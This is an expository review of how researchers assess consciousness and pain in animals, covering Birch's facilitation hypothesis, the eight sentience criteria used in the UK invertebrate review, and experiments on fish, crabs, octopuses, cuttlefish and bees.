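Birch's theory-light approach makes one modest assumption, that conscious perception of a stimulus, compared with unconscious perception of it, facilitates "a cluster of cognitive abilities in relation to that stimulus". He calls this the facilitation hypothesis. If the stimulus and the difficulty of the task stay the same, people can do certain things more easily, or can only do them at all, when they perceive the stimulus consciously. Birch proposes that this is true of conscious perception in general, not just in humans. He leaves it to experiments on humans to establish which abilities belong to the cluster.

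One candidate test is trace conditioning, learning to link two stimuli separated by a gap in time. In experiments by Robert Clark and Larry Squire, people heard a tone and felt a puff of air on the eye about a second later. They learned the link only if they were aware of the relationship. People the researchers distracted could still learn the link if the tone and the puff overlapped.

Another ability that may indicate consciousness is adjusting quickly when a rule is reversed. Travers, Frith and Shea showed people arrowheads that predicted which side of a screen a target would appear on, then later switched the rule. People who consciously saw the arrowheads adapted within 100 trials, but those who perceived them unconsciously did not. Birch also suggests testing whether animals can learn to link stimuli from different senses, such as a smell and a sound, but the evidence that consciousness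 helps with this is mixed.

Birch argues that supporters of all the popular theories of consciousness can accept the facilitation hypothesis, even if they disagree about which abilities consciousness helps with. The hypothesis excludes Huxley's view that consciousness has no effects, and the view that it helps only with telling other people what we perceive. Two other proposals make more specific assumptions. Ginsburg and Jablonka link consciousness to unlimited associative learning, an open-ended package of learning abilities. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt link it to detailed sensory maps that converge in the brain, and link good and bad feelings to complex learning from reward and punishment. These proposals give researchers a more definite list of things to look for, but fewer of them accept that it is the right list.

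Finding one ability from the cluster in a bee would not show much, because the bee might do unconsciously what we can only do consciously. Birch would therefore look for several abilities that come and go together, both as an individual develops and ages and across species. The best evidence would come from masking, which prevents conscious perception of a stimulus, for instance by flashing another image immediately after it. If a mask disabled every ability in the cluster but left the bee's simpler learning intact, that would be evidence that the abilities depend on conscious perception. It would also be evidence that the mask had worked, which a bee cannot report. Birch proposed this mainly as a programme for future research.

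### Eight criteria for pain

Lawmakers often have to decide which animals to protect before such research exists. In 2021 the UK government commissioned a review of the evidence while considering whether its animal welfare laws should cover more invertebrates. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) drew on more than 300 studies of cephalopods and of decapods, the group that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimps. Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) published the review's method with the evidence on decapods in *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*.

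Both publications define sentience as the capacity for any kind of feeling, but their criteria are for pain, because pain has a special place in welfare law and has been studied more. An animal that had visual experiences but never felt pain could be conscious and still meet few of the criteria.

The team revised seven criteria that a working party of the UK's Institute of Medical Ethics published in 1991. The criteria were too narrow in requiring opioid receptors, because an invertebrate's nervous system might regulate pain with other chemicals. They were also too easy to satisfy, because they counted responses similar to ours, which could include reflexes, and persistent reactions to harm, which could be sensitisation. Sensitisation is an increase in an animal's reactivity after a stimulus, and it occurs even in sea anemones, which have no central nervous system.

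| Criterion | What the animal must have or do | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociception | Receptors that respond to harmful stimuli | Very little alone, since an animal could detect harm without feeling it |
| 2. Sensory integration | Brain regions that can combine information from different senses | Nervous systems that only process each signal separately |
| 3. Integrated nociception | Nerve pathways from the harm receptors to those brain regions | Harm signals that only trigger local reflexes |
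| 4. Analgesia | Its own brain chemicals, or drugs such as painkillers, change its response to harm in the way we would expect if they reduced pain | Responses unrelated to pain relief, provided that the drug isn't just making the animal less active |
| 5. Motivational trade-offs | It weighs a harm against a reward, flexibly enough to suggest that it compares them on a common scale | Fixed reflexes, and reflexes that another stimulus simply blocks |
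| 6. Flexible self-protection | It guards, rubs or tends a wound in a way that suggests it represents where the wound is | Automatic withdrawal and general agitation |
| 7. Associative learning | It links harm to a neutral stimulus, or learns new ways to avoid harm | Sensitisation, and habituation, which is getting used to a stimulus |
| 8. Analgesia preference | When injured, it learns to take a painkiller, prefers a place where it can get one, or puts getting one ahead of needs such as food | Drugs that only dull a reflex, without the animal valuing the relief |

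*The requirements paraphrase Crump and colleagues. The last column partly follows their reasons and partly draws out what each criterion implies.*

No criterion is conclusive by itself, though Crump and colleagues regard the eighth as compelling in its own right. They compare harm receptors to eyes, which slightly raise the probability that an animal has conscious vision. In their view, an animal is flexible if it responds to the same harm in different ways depending on the situation, perhaps trying something else if its first response fails. It doesn't have to plan or reflect. Even this standard could be too easy to meet, since a sea anemone's reflex can weaken when another anemone is present. The fifth and sixth criteria therefore require kinds of flexibility that probably need a central brain.

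As a check on the list, the team point out that laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria, and that jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly meet any. This shows that the criteria agree with what most researchers already believed, but it is weaker evidence that they track consciousness, because the team chose them partly to exclude animals without a central nervous system.

### From criteria to a grade

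The reviewers rated their confidence that each group of animals met each criterion, from "no confidence" to "very high confidence", based on the quantity and quality of the evidence. For each group, they then counted the criteria for which their confidence was high or very high.

| Criteria met | Grade | Groups with this many in the 2021 review |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong evidence of sentience | Octopuses (7) |
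| 5–6 | Strong evidence | True crabs (5) |
| 3–4 | Substantial evidence | Squid and cuttlefish (4), hermit crabs and their relatives (3), clawed lobsters and crayfish (3) |
| 2 | Some evidence | Spiny lobsters, caridean shrimps |
| 0–1 | Sentience unknown or unlikely | Nautiluses (1), penaeid shrimps (1) |

A low grade can simply mean that researchers have hardly studied the animals. Octopuses and true crabs have received sustained attention, but few people have tested penaeid shrimps, even though they are farmed commercially. Birch and colleagues were never highly confident that a group failed a criterion. They therefore recommended that welfare law cover all cephalopods and decapods, not just those with the highest grades. They noted that we already extend evidence from laboratory rats to mammals that nobody has tested. The UK government then amended its animal sentience bill to include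 decapods.

The grades rate the evidence, so a higher grade for octopuses doesn't mean octopuses feel more than crabs do. Veit (2022), in *Confidence Levels or Degrees of Sentience?*, takes the longer lists of criteria as a reason to treat sentience as having many dimensions.

Counting also gives every criterion the same weight. An animal that met only the first three would get the same grade as one that traded off harm against reward, tended its wounds and sought out painkillers, although the second is a far better candidate for pain. In *Animal sentience research*, their reply to commentators, Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) reject numerical weights because researchers don't agree about which criteria matter most, and precise numbers would be arbitrary. But equal weights are arbitrary too. Crump and colleagues partly deal with this by treating the grades as a rule of thumb that people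 can depart from if they give a reason.

One commentator, Irvine, objected that a nematode worm would be graded as having "substantial evidence" of sentience because it meets three criteria, although it fails several others. The reply was that those failures could be a good reason to give it a lower grade. Andrews instead concluded that nematodes may be sentient.

### Whether animals could pass unconsciously

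Marian Stamp Dawkins accepts that animals may resemble us, but suggests they may be "like us when we are in unconscious mode". People do many complicated things without being aware of them. If animals do everything that way, they could meet every criterion for consciousness without feeling anything.

Crump and colleagues reply that they found no evidence that people can unconsciously weigh a risk of injury against a reward, tend a wound flexibly or seek out painkillers in sophisticated ways. If animals were like people acting unconsciously, we wouldn't expect them to do things that people have never been shown to do unconsciously. This is a good reply, but its strength depends on how hard researchers have looked for these abilities in people who are unaware of the relevant stimuli.

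The team conceded that the seventh criterion was too generous, because people can probably learn some simple associations unconsciously, such as a link between two stimuli that overlap in time. They suggested requiring more, such as learning across a time gap or learning which actions avoid harm. Evidence on whether people can do the latter unconsciously has changed. A 2007 study suggested that people could learn from rewards and punishments without seeing the relevant cues, but a 2021 study suggested that they could not. Criteria based on human experiments will sometimes need revising as new results come in.

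Patrick Butlin raised a different problem, as did Brian Key and Deborah Brown. Even if people can only do something consciously, animals with very different brains may have evolved a way of doing it unconsciously. The authors accept that this is plausible for any one ability, but argue that it becomes less plausible as the number of abilities grows, because each would need an explanation that doesn't involve consciousness.

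Elwood (2022), in *Pros and cons of a framework for evaluating potential pain in decapods*, is more doubtful about the criteria, even though his own experiments on crabs are part of the evidence. He says the framework helped UK legislators evaluate a complex question, but notes that nobody has investigated some of the criteria in decapods and that others support only weak inferences about pain.

### How much several markers add

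The argument from numbers depends on the markers being independent evidence. Suppose, for example, that we initially give an animal a 10% chance of being conscious, and then find three markers, each twice as likely to occur in a conscious animal as in an unconscious one. If the markers are independent, each one doubles the odds.

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. If the markers are independent, each one doubles the odds, so three markers raise them to 8 to 9, a probability of 8/17, or about 47%.

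If all three markers reflect one underlying ability, such as a flexible learning system that conscious and unconscious animals can both have, then finding the first marker shows that the animal has the ability, and the other two add no evidence. The odds double only once, to 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18%.

| Starting probability | Three independent markers | Three signs of one ability |
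|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 2% |
| 10% | 47% | 18% |
| 50% | 89% | 67% |

*Illustrative figures only. Nobody has measured how much any real marker changes the odds.*

The starting probability that an animal is conscious matters as much as the markers do. Two people who agree on every experiment could still end up at 7% and 89% because they started with different probabilities.

The eight criteria are not independent. An animal can't have pathways from harm receptors to integrative brain regions without having both the receptors and the regions, so any animal that meets the third criterion also meets the first two. Crump and colleagues accept that some criteria imply others, but they prefer a long and varied list to relying on a few markers. A longer list also makes it more likely that someone has tested a neglected species for at least one criterion. These are good reasons for having the list,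 but they don't justify counting five met criteria as five separate pieces of evidence.

This may seem to conflict with Birch's approach, which looks for abilities that occur together, but it matters why they do. Finding the whole cluster is good evidence of consciousness if consciousness produces all the abilities, but not if they cluster because of a learning system that could work unconsciously. Observing that the abilities occur together can't distinguish these explanations, which is why the masking experiments would be so useful.

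### When the markers are missing

Failing a test is different from never having been tested. The 2021 review used "low confidence" for thin evidence, and several commentators worried that readers would think the animals had failed the tests. The reviewers have since added the label "no research found" in a review of insects. They also acknowledge that negative results are harder to publish, which could help explain why they found no clear failures.

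Even if an animal clearly fails the tests, it is uncertain what we should conclude. Branding's *Can a marker approach exclude?* describes two positions. On the "symmetry" view, an animal that lacks enough of the markers probably isn't conscious. Crump and colleagues seem to hold this view, since they say sentience is unlikely if high-quality research shows that the indicators are absent. On the "asymmetry" view, markers can only count in favour of consciousness, and their absence isn't evidence either way.

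Branding argues that each way of choosing markers of consciousness can run into trouble. Markers taken from a theory of human consciousness might miss animals whose consciousness works by a different mechanism. Similarly, someone who had only studied corkscrews might conclude that a wine bottle can't be opened without a screw, although some openers use air pressure. We could study other kinds of bottle opener because we can see whether the bottle opens, but we can't identify other kinds of conscious animal without already having a general theory of consciousness.

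Another method, a version of which Andrews has developed, starts from the features that make us see other people as conscious and looks for whatever tends to accompany them. In Branding's simplified example, human-like facial expressions lead us to primates, primates lead us to a part of the brain called the prefrontal cortex, and that leads us to other mammals. But our first samples might be unrepresentative, in which case the markers we draw from them could miss some conscious animals. Branding compares such markers to a metal detector that responds to gold and misses titanium.

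Starting from the function of consciousness, as Birch does, looks more promising, because we can test whether an animal lacks the relevant abilities. But consciousness might do different things in different animals, just as the protein keratin forms scales and claws in reptiles but fur in mammals. We could also try to show that phenomenal consciousness never occurs without access consciousness, so that an animal lacking the abilities that depend on access would have no experience. But this would probably require a general theory of consciousness. Branding concludes that markers cannot show that an animal lacks consciousness, but allows that people with different views on these questions could reasonably disagree.

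Branding is right that missing markers are often weak evidence against consciousness, but they must still be some evidence. If finding a marker would make consciousness more likely, then establishing that it is absent must make consciousness at least slightly less likely. Similarly, a silent metal detector is some evidence that there is no metal, because it rules out all the metals the machine can detect.

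How much a marker's absence lowers the probability that an animal is conscious depends on how common the marker is. Suppose that 80% of conscious species have a marker and 40% of unconscious species do. Finding it doubles the odds of consciousness, and establishing its absence cuts them to a third, so a 10% probability falls to about 4%. If the figures are instead 2% and 1%, finding the marker still doubles the odds, but establishing its absence only lowers the probability from 10% to 9.9%. We don't know the real figures for any marker, and we can't measure them without knowing which animals are conscious. Still, conversation is clearly excellent evidence of consciousness, and its absence in other animals is very weak evidence against it, because no other species converses as we do.

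Having harm receptors is weak evidence that an animal feels pain, but if careful work showed that an animal had no way of detecting damage, that would be a strong reason to doubt that injuries hurt it. It might still have other experiences, such as seeing, smelling or feeling warm.

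## What animals do after injury, reward and threat

Most behavioural markers of consciousness are things an animal does when something good or bad happens to it. Researchers have looked for them by injecting trout with acid, giving crabs electric shocks, and offering bees hot feeders or small balls to roll. At best, these experiments rule out some of the ways an animal could behave the same way without feeling anything.

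### Trout with acid in their lips

In 2003, Lynne Sneddon, Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle published the best-known experiment on fish pain. They injected acetic acid or bee venom, both of which cause pain in people, into the lips of rainbow trout. They injected a third group with salt water and handled a fourth group without injecting it.

According to *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*, fish in all four groups breathed faster and stopped feeding, but those given acid or venom breathed faster still and took longer to start feeding again. They also rocked from side to side on the gravel, and the fish given acid rubbed their lips against the gravel and the tank walls. *Physiological and Behavioural Responses to Noxious Stimuli in the Atlantic Cod* reports that a painkiller reduced the rocking and rubbing.

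The two control groups show that the stress of being handled or pricked with a needle doesn't explain the difference. The injected fish weren't generally ill, since they swam and used their shelter as much as the others. But trout might rub an irritated lip without feeling it, just as people scratch in their sleep. The painkiller's effect doesn't settle whether they feel it, because a drug that weakens the signal from a wound would reduce an automatic response too.

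Later experiments on zebrafish have the same limitation. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* describes adult fish that writhed and circled near the surface after an injection of acid into the belly. Morphine prevented this, and a drug that blocks morphine counteracted its effect. Five-day-old larvae swam less in dilute acid, but not if they had first been in water containing aspirin, lidocaine or morphine. These results could mean that very young fish feel pain, or that the response needs only a very simple nervous system.

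### The sceptics about fish

Brian Key, Ben Diggles and several colleagues, who call themselves "organized skeptics", deny that there is good evidence of pain in fish. Their main argument is that fish lack a cerebral cortex, but they also dispute the behavioural evidence, because they think harmful stimuli can set off protective movements without any awareness. In a 2014 paper, James Rose, Diggles and others pointed out that fish often feed and behave normally soon after surgery, or after an angler has caught and released them.

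An animal can resume feeding after an injury and still have learned from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence Concerning Animal Consciousness* cites a 1970 study in which pike that had been hooked once avoided artificial lures for up to a year. Being hooked therefore had a lasting effect on the pike, but this does not show that they felt pain.

Georgia Mason and Michelle Lavery raised a different objection in 2022. They looked at responses in systems that most people assume feel nothing, including plants, spinal cords cut off from the brain, mammals without most of their forebrain, and people who are unaware of a stimulus. Such systems can withdraw from harm, react as if emotional, respond less after a painkiller, and learn some simple associations. Mason and Lavery call these responses "red herrings" and conclude that nobody yet has good evidence on whether fish feel anything.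 They think some kinds of working memory and more complex learning might be better tests, and they still support protecting fish as a precaution.

This objection is more troubling than the cortex argument because it doesn't depend on a theory of which brain structures matter. It applies to most of the trout results. But a response that can occur without feeling might still be more common in animals that feel, which would make it weak evidence of feeling. The objection also applies to much of the evidence of pain in rats, and few people doubt that rats feel pain. Our confidence about rats must therefore come largely from their close relationship to us, and that argument is weaker for fish.

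Some fish researchers are less cautious. *Fish welfare in a changing world* describes emotional states in fish as good or bad experiences that guide memory and help the animal anticipate events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a middle position, that the experiments show consciousness is a realistic possibility in all adult fish but don't prove it. This seems right, because the experiments rule out the simplest reflexes as explanations but not more complicated unconscious responses.

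### Crabs that leave their shells

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and are vulnerable without one. In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Some crabs left, but those in shells from a preferred snail species were less likely to leave. Most stayed. When Elwood and Appel offered these crabs another shell, they approached it sooner and spent less time inspecting it than crabs that had not been shocked. In a related experiment, the same researchers needed a higher voltage to drive crabs out of a preferred kind of shell.

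Elwood and Barry Magee later found that crabs were less likely to leave after a shock if they could smell a predator. This makes sense if the crabs were weighing the risk of another shock against the risk of being eaten.

A fixed reflex would drive the crab out at the same voltage whatever its shell was like. The crabs' later interest in new shells also shows that the shock still affected them after it ended. But there are simpler explanations than the crabs weighing one thing against another. For example, the smell of a predator might make all crabs cling to their shells. Even if the crabs did weigh their options, they might have done it unconsciously.

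Crabs also attend to injuries. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, found that crabs with acid in one leg rubbed it and held it off the floor, and some shed the leg. Morphine changed other behaviour but did not reduce the crabs' responses to the acid. This is only weak evidence against pain, since crabs might regulate pain with different chemicals.

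### Octopuses that avoid a room

A severed octopus arm still withdraws from a pinch or from acid, so withdrawal is weak evidence of what the octopus feels. In 2021 Robyn Crook tested whether an injury would change which place an octopus preferred, a response the arm could not produce alone. Crook put pygmy octopuses in a tank with a spotted chamber at one end and a striped chamber at the other, and recorded which chamber each octopus preferred. The next day Crook sedated the octopuses, injected dilute acetic acid into one arm of each, let them recover from the sedation, and confined them to their preferred chamber for 20 minutes.

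When allowed to choose a chamber about five hours later, the eight octopuses injected with acid avoided the one they had originally preferred. Seven octopuses injected with only salt water did not change their preference. The octopuses were sedated during the injection and entered the chamber later, so they probably learned to avoid the aftermath rather than the needle. Those given acid also groomed the injection site with their beaks and stripped off a small patch of skin.

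In a second experiment, Crook injected octopuses with acid, confined them to their preferred chamber, and then gave them lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, before confining them to the other chamber. These octopuses came to prefer the second chamber. Octopuses given lidocaine without acid in their arms did not, so the drug was not attractive in itself.

In *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, Schnell, Browning and colleagues point out that Crook's experiment lacked a control needed to show that injured octopuses value pain relief. No group received acid and then salt water instead of lidocaine. There were only two chambers, so an octopus that avoided the acid chamber would spend more time in the other one whether or not it had felt relief there. Schnell and colleagues accept that the octopuses learned to avoid the chamber associated with acid, but have only medium confidence that octopuses seek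 pain relief.

The octopus experiments rule out a reflex in the arm as the explanation, because the animal had to connect the state of its arm with what it saw around it. But an unconscious learning process in the brain could still have lowered the value of a place where harm signals were arriving. Tests of this kind can also be hard to interpret in mammals. Calves that had their horn buds removed preferred a pen where they had received one additional painkiller, but spent less time in a pen where they had received a different one. The researchers suspected that the second drug had worn off too early.

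### Wound care in cuttlefish, and its absence in squid

In *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish*, Kuo, Sneddon and colleagues (2022) injected acetic acid into one arm of young cuttlefish and filmed them for ten minutes. The cuttlefish touched the spot with their other arms, and for longer after a stronger dose. When the researchers injected lidocaine at the same time, the cuttlefish groomed much less.

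Cuttlefish that were only sedated did not groom, and those injected with seawater or lidocaine alone groomed very little. These controls rule out handling, sedation and the needle as explanations for the grooming. But each of the seven groups had only five or six animals, and Kuo and colleagues don't mention whether the person timing the grooming knew which injection each animal had received.

Kuo and colleagues conclude that the cuttlefish were aware of the damage, which goes further than their evidence. Lidocaine blocks signals in the nerves near the injection, so its effect shows that those signals caused the grooming, but not whether the cuttlefish felt them.

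Cephalopods respond to injury in different ways. After a crushing injury, octopuses held the wounded arm in their beaks for at least ten minutes, and six hours later three of five were wrapping their other arms around it. Injured squid don't tend their wounds, even though they can reach nearby parts of the body. Instead, they become more sensitive over their whole body and flee from threats sooner. If squid feel pain, they may not know where the injury is, and the pain could be a general feeling of being unwell or in danger.

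Schnell and colleagues found no properly controlled test of motivational trade-offs in any cephalopod. For example, octopuses eventually stop attacking hermit crabs that carry stinging anemones, but nobody tested whether they would put up with more stings for better food. The published version of their review, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), concludes that octopuses and cuttlefish meet six of the eight criteria for sentience, squid five and nautiluses one. Compared with the 2021 review, the count is lower for octopuses and higher for cuttlefish and squid.

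### Bees and heat

Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested whether bees would tolerate heat for better food. They let 41 bees from eight colonies feed one at a time from four feeders. Two always contained a 40% sugar solution, and the other two contained 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. Pink and yellow markers distinguished the two pairs. The researchers then heated the two feeders that always contained 40% to 55 °C.

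When all four feeders were equally sweet, heating two of them reduced the share of the bees' visits to those two from half to about 30%. The bees were more willing to use the hot feeders when the cool ones contained weaker sugar. The evidence that heat changed the effect of sugar was modest, since a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

Bees cannot tell how sweet the solution is without tasting it. At first they often landed on feeders and left without drinking, but by the end they did this less than half as often, so they had apparently learned to use colour or position. Their decision depended on memory, so it was not a reflex triggered by hot feet and a sweet taste together. It could still be a brain process that compares expected sugar with expected heat without any feeling. Researchers have described simpler trade-offs, based on direct sensing, even in a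 roundworm.

Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues later touched one antenna of 30 bumblebees with a probe heated to 65 °C, touched 28 others with an unheated probe, and held 24 without touching their antennae (*Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, 2024). In the first two minutes, bees touched with the hot probe groomed that antenna for about seven seconds on average and the other for less than one. Bees touched with the unheated probe groomed both antennae for about the same length of time.

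The effect was brief. Over the full 25 minutes, bees groomed whichever antenna the probe had touched, with no significant difference between heated and unheated probes. Gibbons and colleagues suggest that the harm signals stopped after about two minutes because the burn was mild.

The comparison with a cold probe rules out a reaction to touch alone, and the comparison between antennae rules out general agitation. But insects also groom themselves when nothing is likely to hurt. In *To be on the safe site*, 80% of bumblebees cleaned their heads after researchers put pollen there. Heat might set off the same cleaning routine more strongly than touch does. Gibbons and colleagues point out that signals from the antenna go straight to the brain, so the grooming isn't like a spinal reflex, but brains also control many unconscious movements.

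### Insects that go on eating

The traditional argument against pain in insects is that they behave normally after severe injuries. In 1984 Craig Eisemann and his colleagues described a locust that went on feeding while a mantis ate it. They also noted that an insect with a crushed foot will press it against the ground as hard as before. A mammal with a similar injury would usually limp.

Gibbons and colleagues reply that nobody had measured such behaviour or compared it with a control group. Anecdotes on the other side describe moth caterpillars turning to touch a pinched leg with their mouthparts and cockroaches grooming a punctured abdomen, but nobody measured these responses either. The bumblebee experiment shows that at least one insect attends to a harmed body part.

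The locust might also be a poor example, because mammals can suppress pain when they have something urgent to do. But suppression doesn't easily explain why an insect would press on a crushed foot when it isn't in a hurry. Insects might feel pain from some kinds of harm and not others. Many are sensitive to heat, for instance, whereas the injuries in the traditional argument are mostly crushing and loss of body parts.

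In 2017 Julia Groening and colleagues put a clip on one leg of some honeybees and cut off part of a leg in others, then let them choose between plain sugar solution and sugar solution containing morphine. Neither injury made the bees prefer the morphine. Bees with an amputation drank more of both solutions, perhaps because healing takes energy. The study is only weak evidence that these injuries don't cause bees pain, since morphine may not relieve pain in bees.

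According to Gibbons and colleagues, adult bees, wasps and ants as a group now meet five of the eight criteria, enough for the grade of "strong evidence". They have harm receptors and brain regions that combine the senses, and they learn from unpleasant experiences. The evidence for the other two criteria, the trade-off and the grooming, comes from one experiment each, both on the same species of bumblebee.

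### Learned helplessness without a head

Some behaviour that looks emotional can occur without a brain. After repeated shocks they can't escape, many animals stop trying to escape even when they could. Psychologists call this learned helplessness, and it resembles human despair. But *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that rats with severed spinal cords and cockroaches without heads can develop it too.

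Antidepressants relieve a depression-like state in some insects. Crickets that keep losing fights, for example, go into a long-lasting state of this kind, and drugs that act on the serotonin system make them more resilient. Chittka and colleagues think antidepressants would be unlikely to relieve such a state in an animal whose brain was disconnected. The drugs' effect therefore suggests that the state in intact crickets involves the brain, but serotonin also affects processes that have nothing to do with mood.

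A threat can also change how bees treat harmless things. After a robotic spider briefly trapped bumblebees on some artificial flowers, the bees also began to reject safe flowers, often after hovering to inspect them. A person might do this out of fear, but a bee might simply need less evidence of danger before it leaves, whether or not it feels anything.

### Playing with balls

In Scientific American's *The Secret to Understanding Animal Consciousness May Be Joy*, Jeff Sebo, one of the philosophers behind the New York Declaration, recommends looking for signs of joy as well as pain, partly because experiments on pain require hurting animals that might feel it. He mentions play, optimism, and the high-pitched calls that rats make when tickled.

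In 2022 Hiruni Samadi Galpayage Dona and colleagues published an experiment in which 45 bumblebees could walk straight to their food or turn aside into an area with small wooden balls. The balls had no sugar on them, but the bees rolled them, some only once and one 117 times. Younger bees rolled more than older ones, as with play in many mammals. In a second experiment, 42 other bees had access to two chambers of different colours, one with balls and one without. After the researchers removed the balls, the bees preferred the colour of the chamber where the balls had been.

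Chittka and colleagues note that bees soon give up on flowers that contain no nectar. The bees in the experiment kept returning to the balls, so they were probably not looking for food. The colour preference also shows that rolling was rewarding, in the sense that it changed what the bees chose later. Rolling might still have been an instinct that helps young bees practise handling flowers, with a reward signal in the brain that produces no enjoyment. But children's play is probably also an instinct that develops skills, and children enjoy it, so an instinct with this function can still be pleasurable.

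### Optimistic bees and pessimistic fish

People in a bad mood tend to expect the worst when a situation is unclear. Researchers apply this idea to animals in the judgement-bias test, first developed for rats. They teach an animal that one signal means something good and another means something bad or nothing, then present a signal halfway between. An animal that responds to the halfway signal as if it meant something good counts as optimistic.

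In one version for bumblebees, a blue target on the left of a wall held sugar water and a green target on the right did not. Bees flew to blue without delay and hesitated over green. They flew to a turquoise target in the middle faster if they had just received a tiny, unexpected drop of sugar. This effect depends on dopamine, a chemical involved in reward.

*Do Insects Have Emotions?* offers a simpler explanation, that an unexpected drop of sugar increases a bee's appetite and so makes it more willing to accept doubtful food sources. Chittka and colleagues reply that motivation is a mental state too, so this replaces one emotional explanation with another. The reply is weak, because mental states can be unconscious and the disagreement is partly about whether the bees feel anything.

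*Shared feelings?* (Mendl, 2026), a commentary on work by Romero-Gonzalez and colleagues, describes a more recent design that deals with part of the problem. Bees learned that the right arm of a blue maze held strong sugar solution and the left arm of a green maze held weaker solution, with water in the other arm each time. In a maze of an intermediate colour, bees that had just received a surprise reward were more likely than others to choose the arm associated with strong sugar. General arousal might make a bee move faster, but it would give the bee no reason to prefer that arm. The result therefore excludes general arousal, but still allows an unconscious change in how much reward the bee expects.

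Researchers gave zebrafish a similar test. One arm of a maze led to food, and in another a net chased the fish. Some of the fish had a mutation that disables telomerase, an enzyme that helps cells keep dividing. At four months old, these mutants took longer than normal fish to enter an arm with intermediate cues. Both kinds of fish responded similarly to the familiar arms, so the mutants could probably see the cues and swim normally. The researchers found no such difference at nine months. The test may have detected a change in expectations, but it is weaker evidence of mood than the bee experiments because it compared genetic types, not fish in different moods.

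### Whether bees catch moods from each other

Romero-Gonzalez and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) also tested whether one bee's state could affect another bee. A bee that had just drunk sugar spent 30 seconds with a second bee that had drunk none. The second bee then visited ambiguously coloured artificial flowers about as fast as if it had drunk the sugar itself, and faster than bees that had met an unrewarded companion. Each treatment had 24 bees.

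The effect disappeared in the dark, so smell alone doesn't explain it. It appeared when a long transparent partition separated the bees, but not when a short one did. Romero-Gonzalez and colleagues think the long partition forced the bees to stay close enough to see each other well. Mendl notes that comparing how much time the bees spent close together could test this.

Mendl considers this the first evidence of emotional contagion in an invertebrate, but does not think it shows that bees consciously feel the states they pass on. Another possible explanation, which does not require a good mood, is that a bee that sees an excited companion expects food nearby and so approaches flowers it is unsure about faster.

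All these experiments measure valence in the sense of how an animal evaluates things, which a brain might do unconsciously. Vision researchers can use masking to compare conscious with unconscious seeing, but there is no comparably good method for feelings. Browning and Birch, in *Animal sentience*, call developing one a key priority.

### Bumblebees that seem to lick their lips

Newborn babies and baby rats lick their lips after tasting something sweet and gape after something bitter. In July 2026, Yonghe Zhou and colleagues reported similar reactions in bumblebees. In *Bees 'facial expressions' may be a sign of their inner lives* (2026), co-author Andrew Barron describes how a bee that had finished a drop of sugar water kept extending and retracting her tongue in empty air. After salty water, she backed away, shook her head and wiped her tongue. *Bumblebees Seem to 'Lick Their Lips' After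 Sweet Treats*, in Smithsonian magazine, reports that the bees came from 18 colonies and reacted to bitter water much as they did to salty water.

To test whether these were fixed reactions to particular chemicals, the researchers dehydrated some bees by briefly warming them to 40 °C. These bees drank the dilute salty water and then extended their tongues, as other bees do after sugar.

The researchers also treated bees with chemicals that affect the brain. Dopamine and octopamine made them keener on sugar but did not increase the tongue movements afterwards. Anandamide, which has some of the same effects as the active ingredient of cannabis, increased the tongue movements without making the bees keener. Asian Scientist's *Bumblebees Make 'Yum' And 'Eww' Faces, Study Finds* (2026) compares this to the difference between wanting and liking in mammals, which can strongly want something they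 don't much enjoy.

These results rule out a fixed reflex to sweetness or salt, and show that the tongue movements reflect more than how much the bee wants to feed. But in 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren found that rats whose forebrains they had disconnected still made the usual faces in response to tastes, and still accepted less food when they had recently eaten. So a reaction to taste that depends on the body's needs can occur without most of the brain. Either these rats still had some feelings, as people who locate consciousness in the midbrain might say, or the bees' reactions are weak evidence of pleasure.

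The study gives researchers a visible reaction that they can measure in a fraction of a second. They could now test whether it occurs alongside other signs of a good mood, such as optimism in the judgement-bias test. Barron doesn't claim that the study proves bees have emotions.

### Cabanac's line between reptiles and amphibians

The physiologist Michel Cabanac argued that reptiles, birds and mammals have conscious emotions, and that amphibians and fish don't. In his theory, a conscious animal has a private model of the world in which it can try out possible actions, and it uses pleasure and pain as a common scale for choosing between them.

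Cabanac and his colleagues based this partly on experiments. Gentle handling raised body temperature in reptiles, a response known as emotional fever, but not in amphibians. Reptiles also learned to avoid a flavour if a drug made them ill after they tasted it, but amphibians did not. Cabanac added that nobody had seen amphibians play, and that reptiles make trade-offs and take detours to reach a goal.

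These differences are real, but they are weak evidence that amphibians feel nothing. Few experiments looked for these signs, and each could be missing for reasons unrelated to emotion. A frog that swallows its prey whole, for example, might have little use for learning to avoid flavours. Poison dart frogs have since been seen doing things that look like play, and they use something like a mental map when they carry water to their eggs or move tadpoles to new pools.

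A finding in fish also poses a problem for Cabanac's line. In 2015 Sonia Rey and colleagues reported that zebrafish moved to warmer water after being held in a net, and interpreted this as emotional fever. Key and other sceptics disputed the interpretation. If Rey and colleagues are right, amphibians lost a response that fish and reptiles both have, the response evolved more than once, or Cabanac's tests missed it in amphibians.

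There is little other evidence about amphibians. They have nerve pathways for harm signals, learn to avoid harmful stimuli, prefer natural surroundings, and sometimes prefer the company of particular individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the best case for consciousness in amphibians comes from the brain structures they share with other vertebrates rather than from their behaviour.

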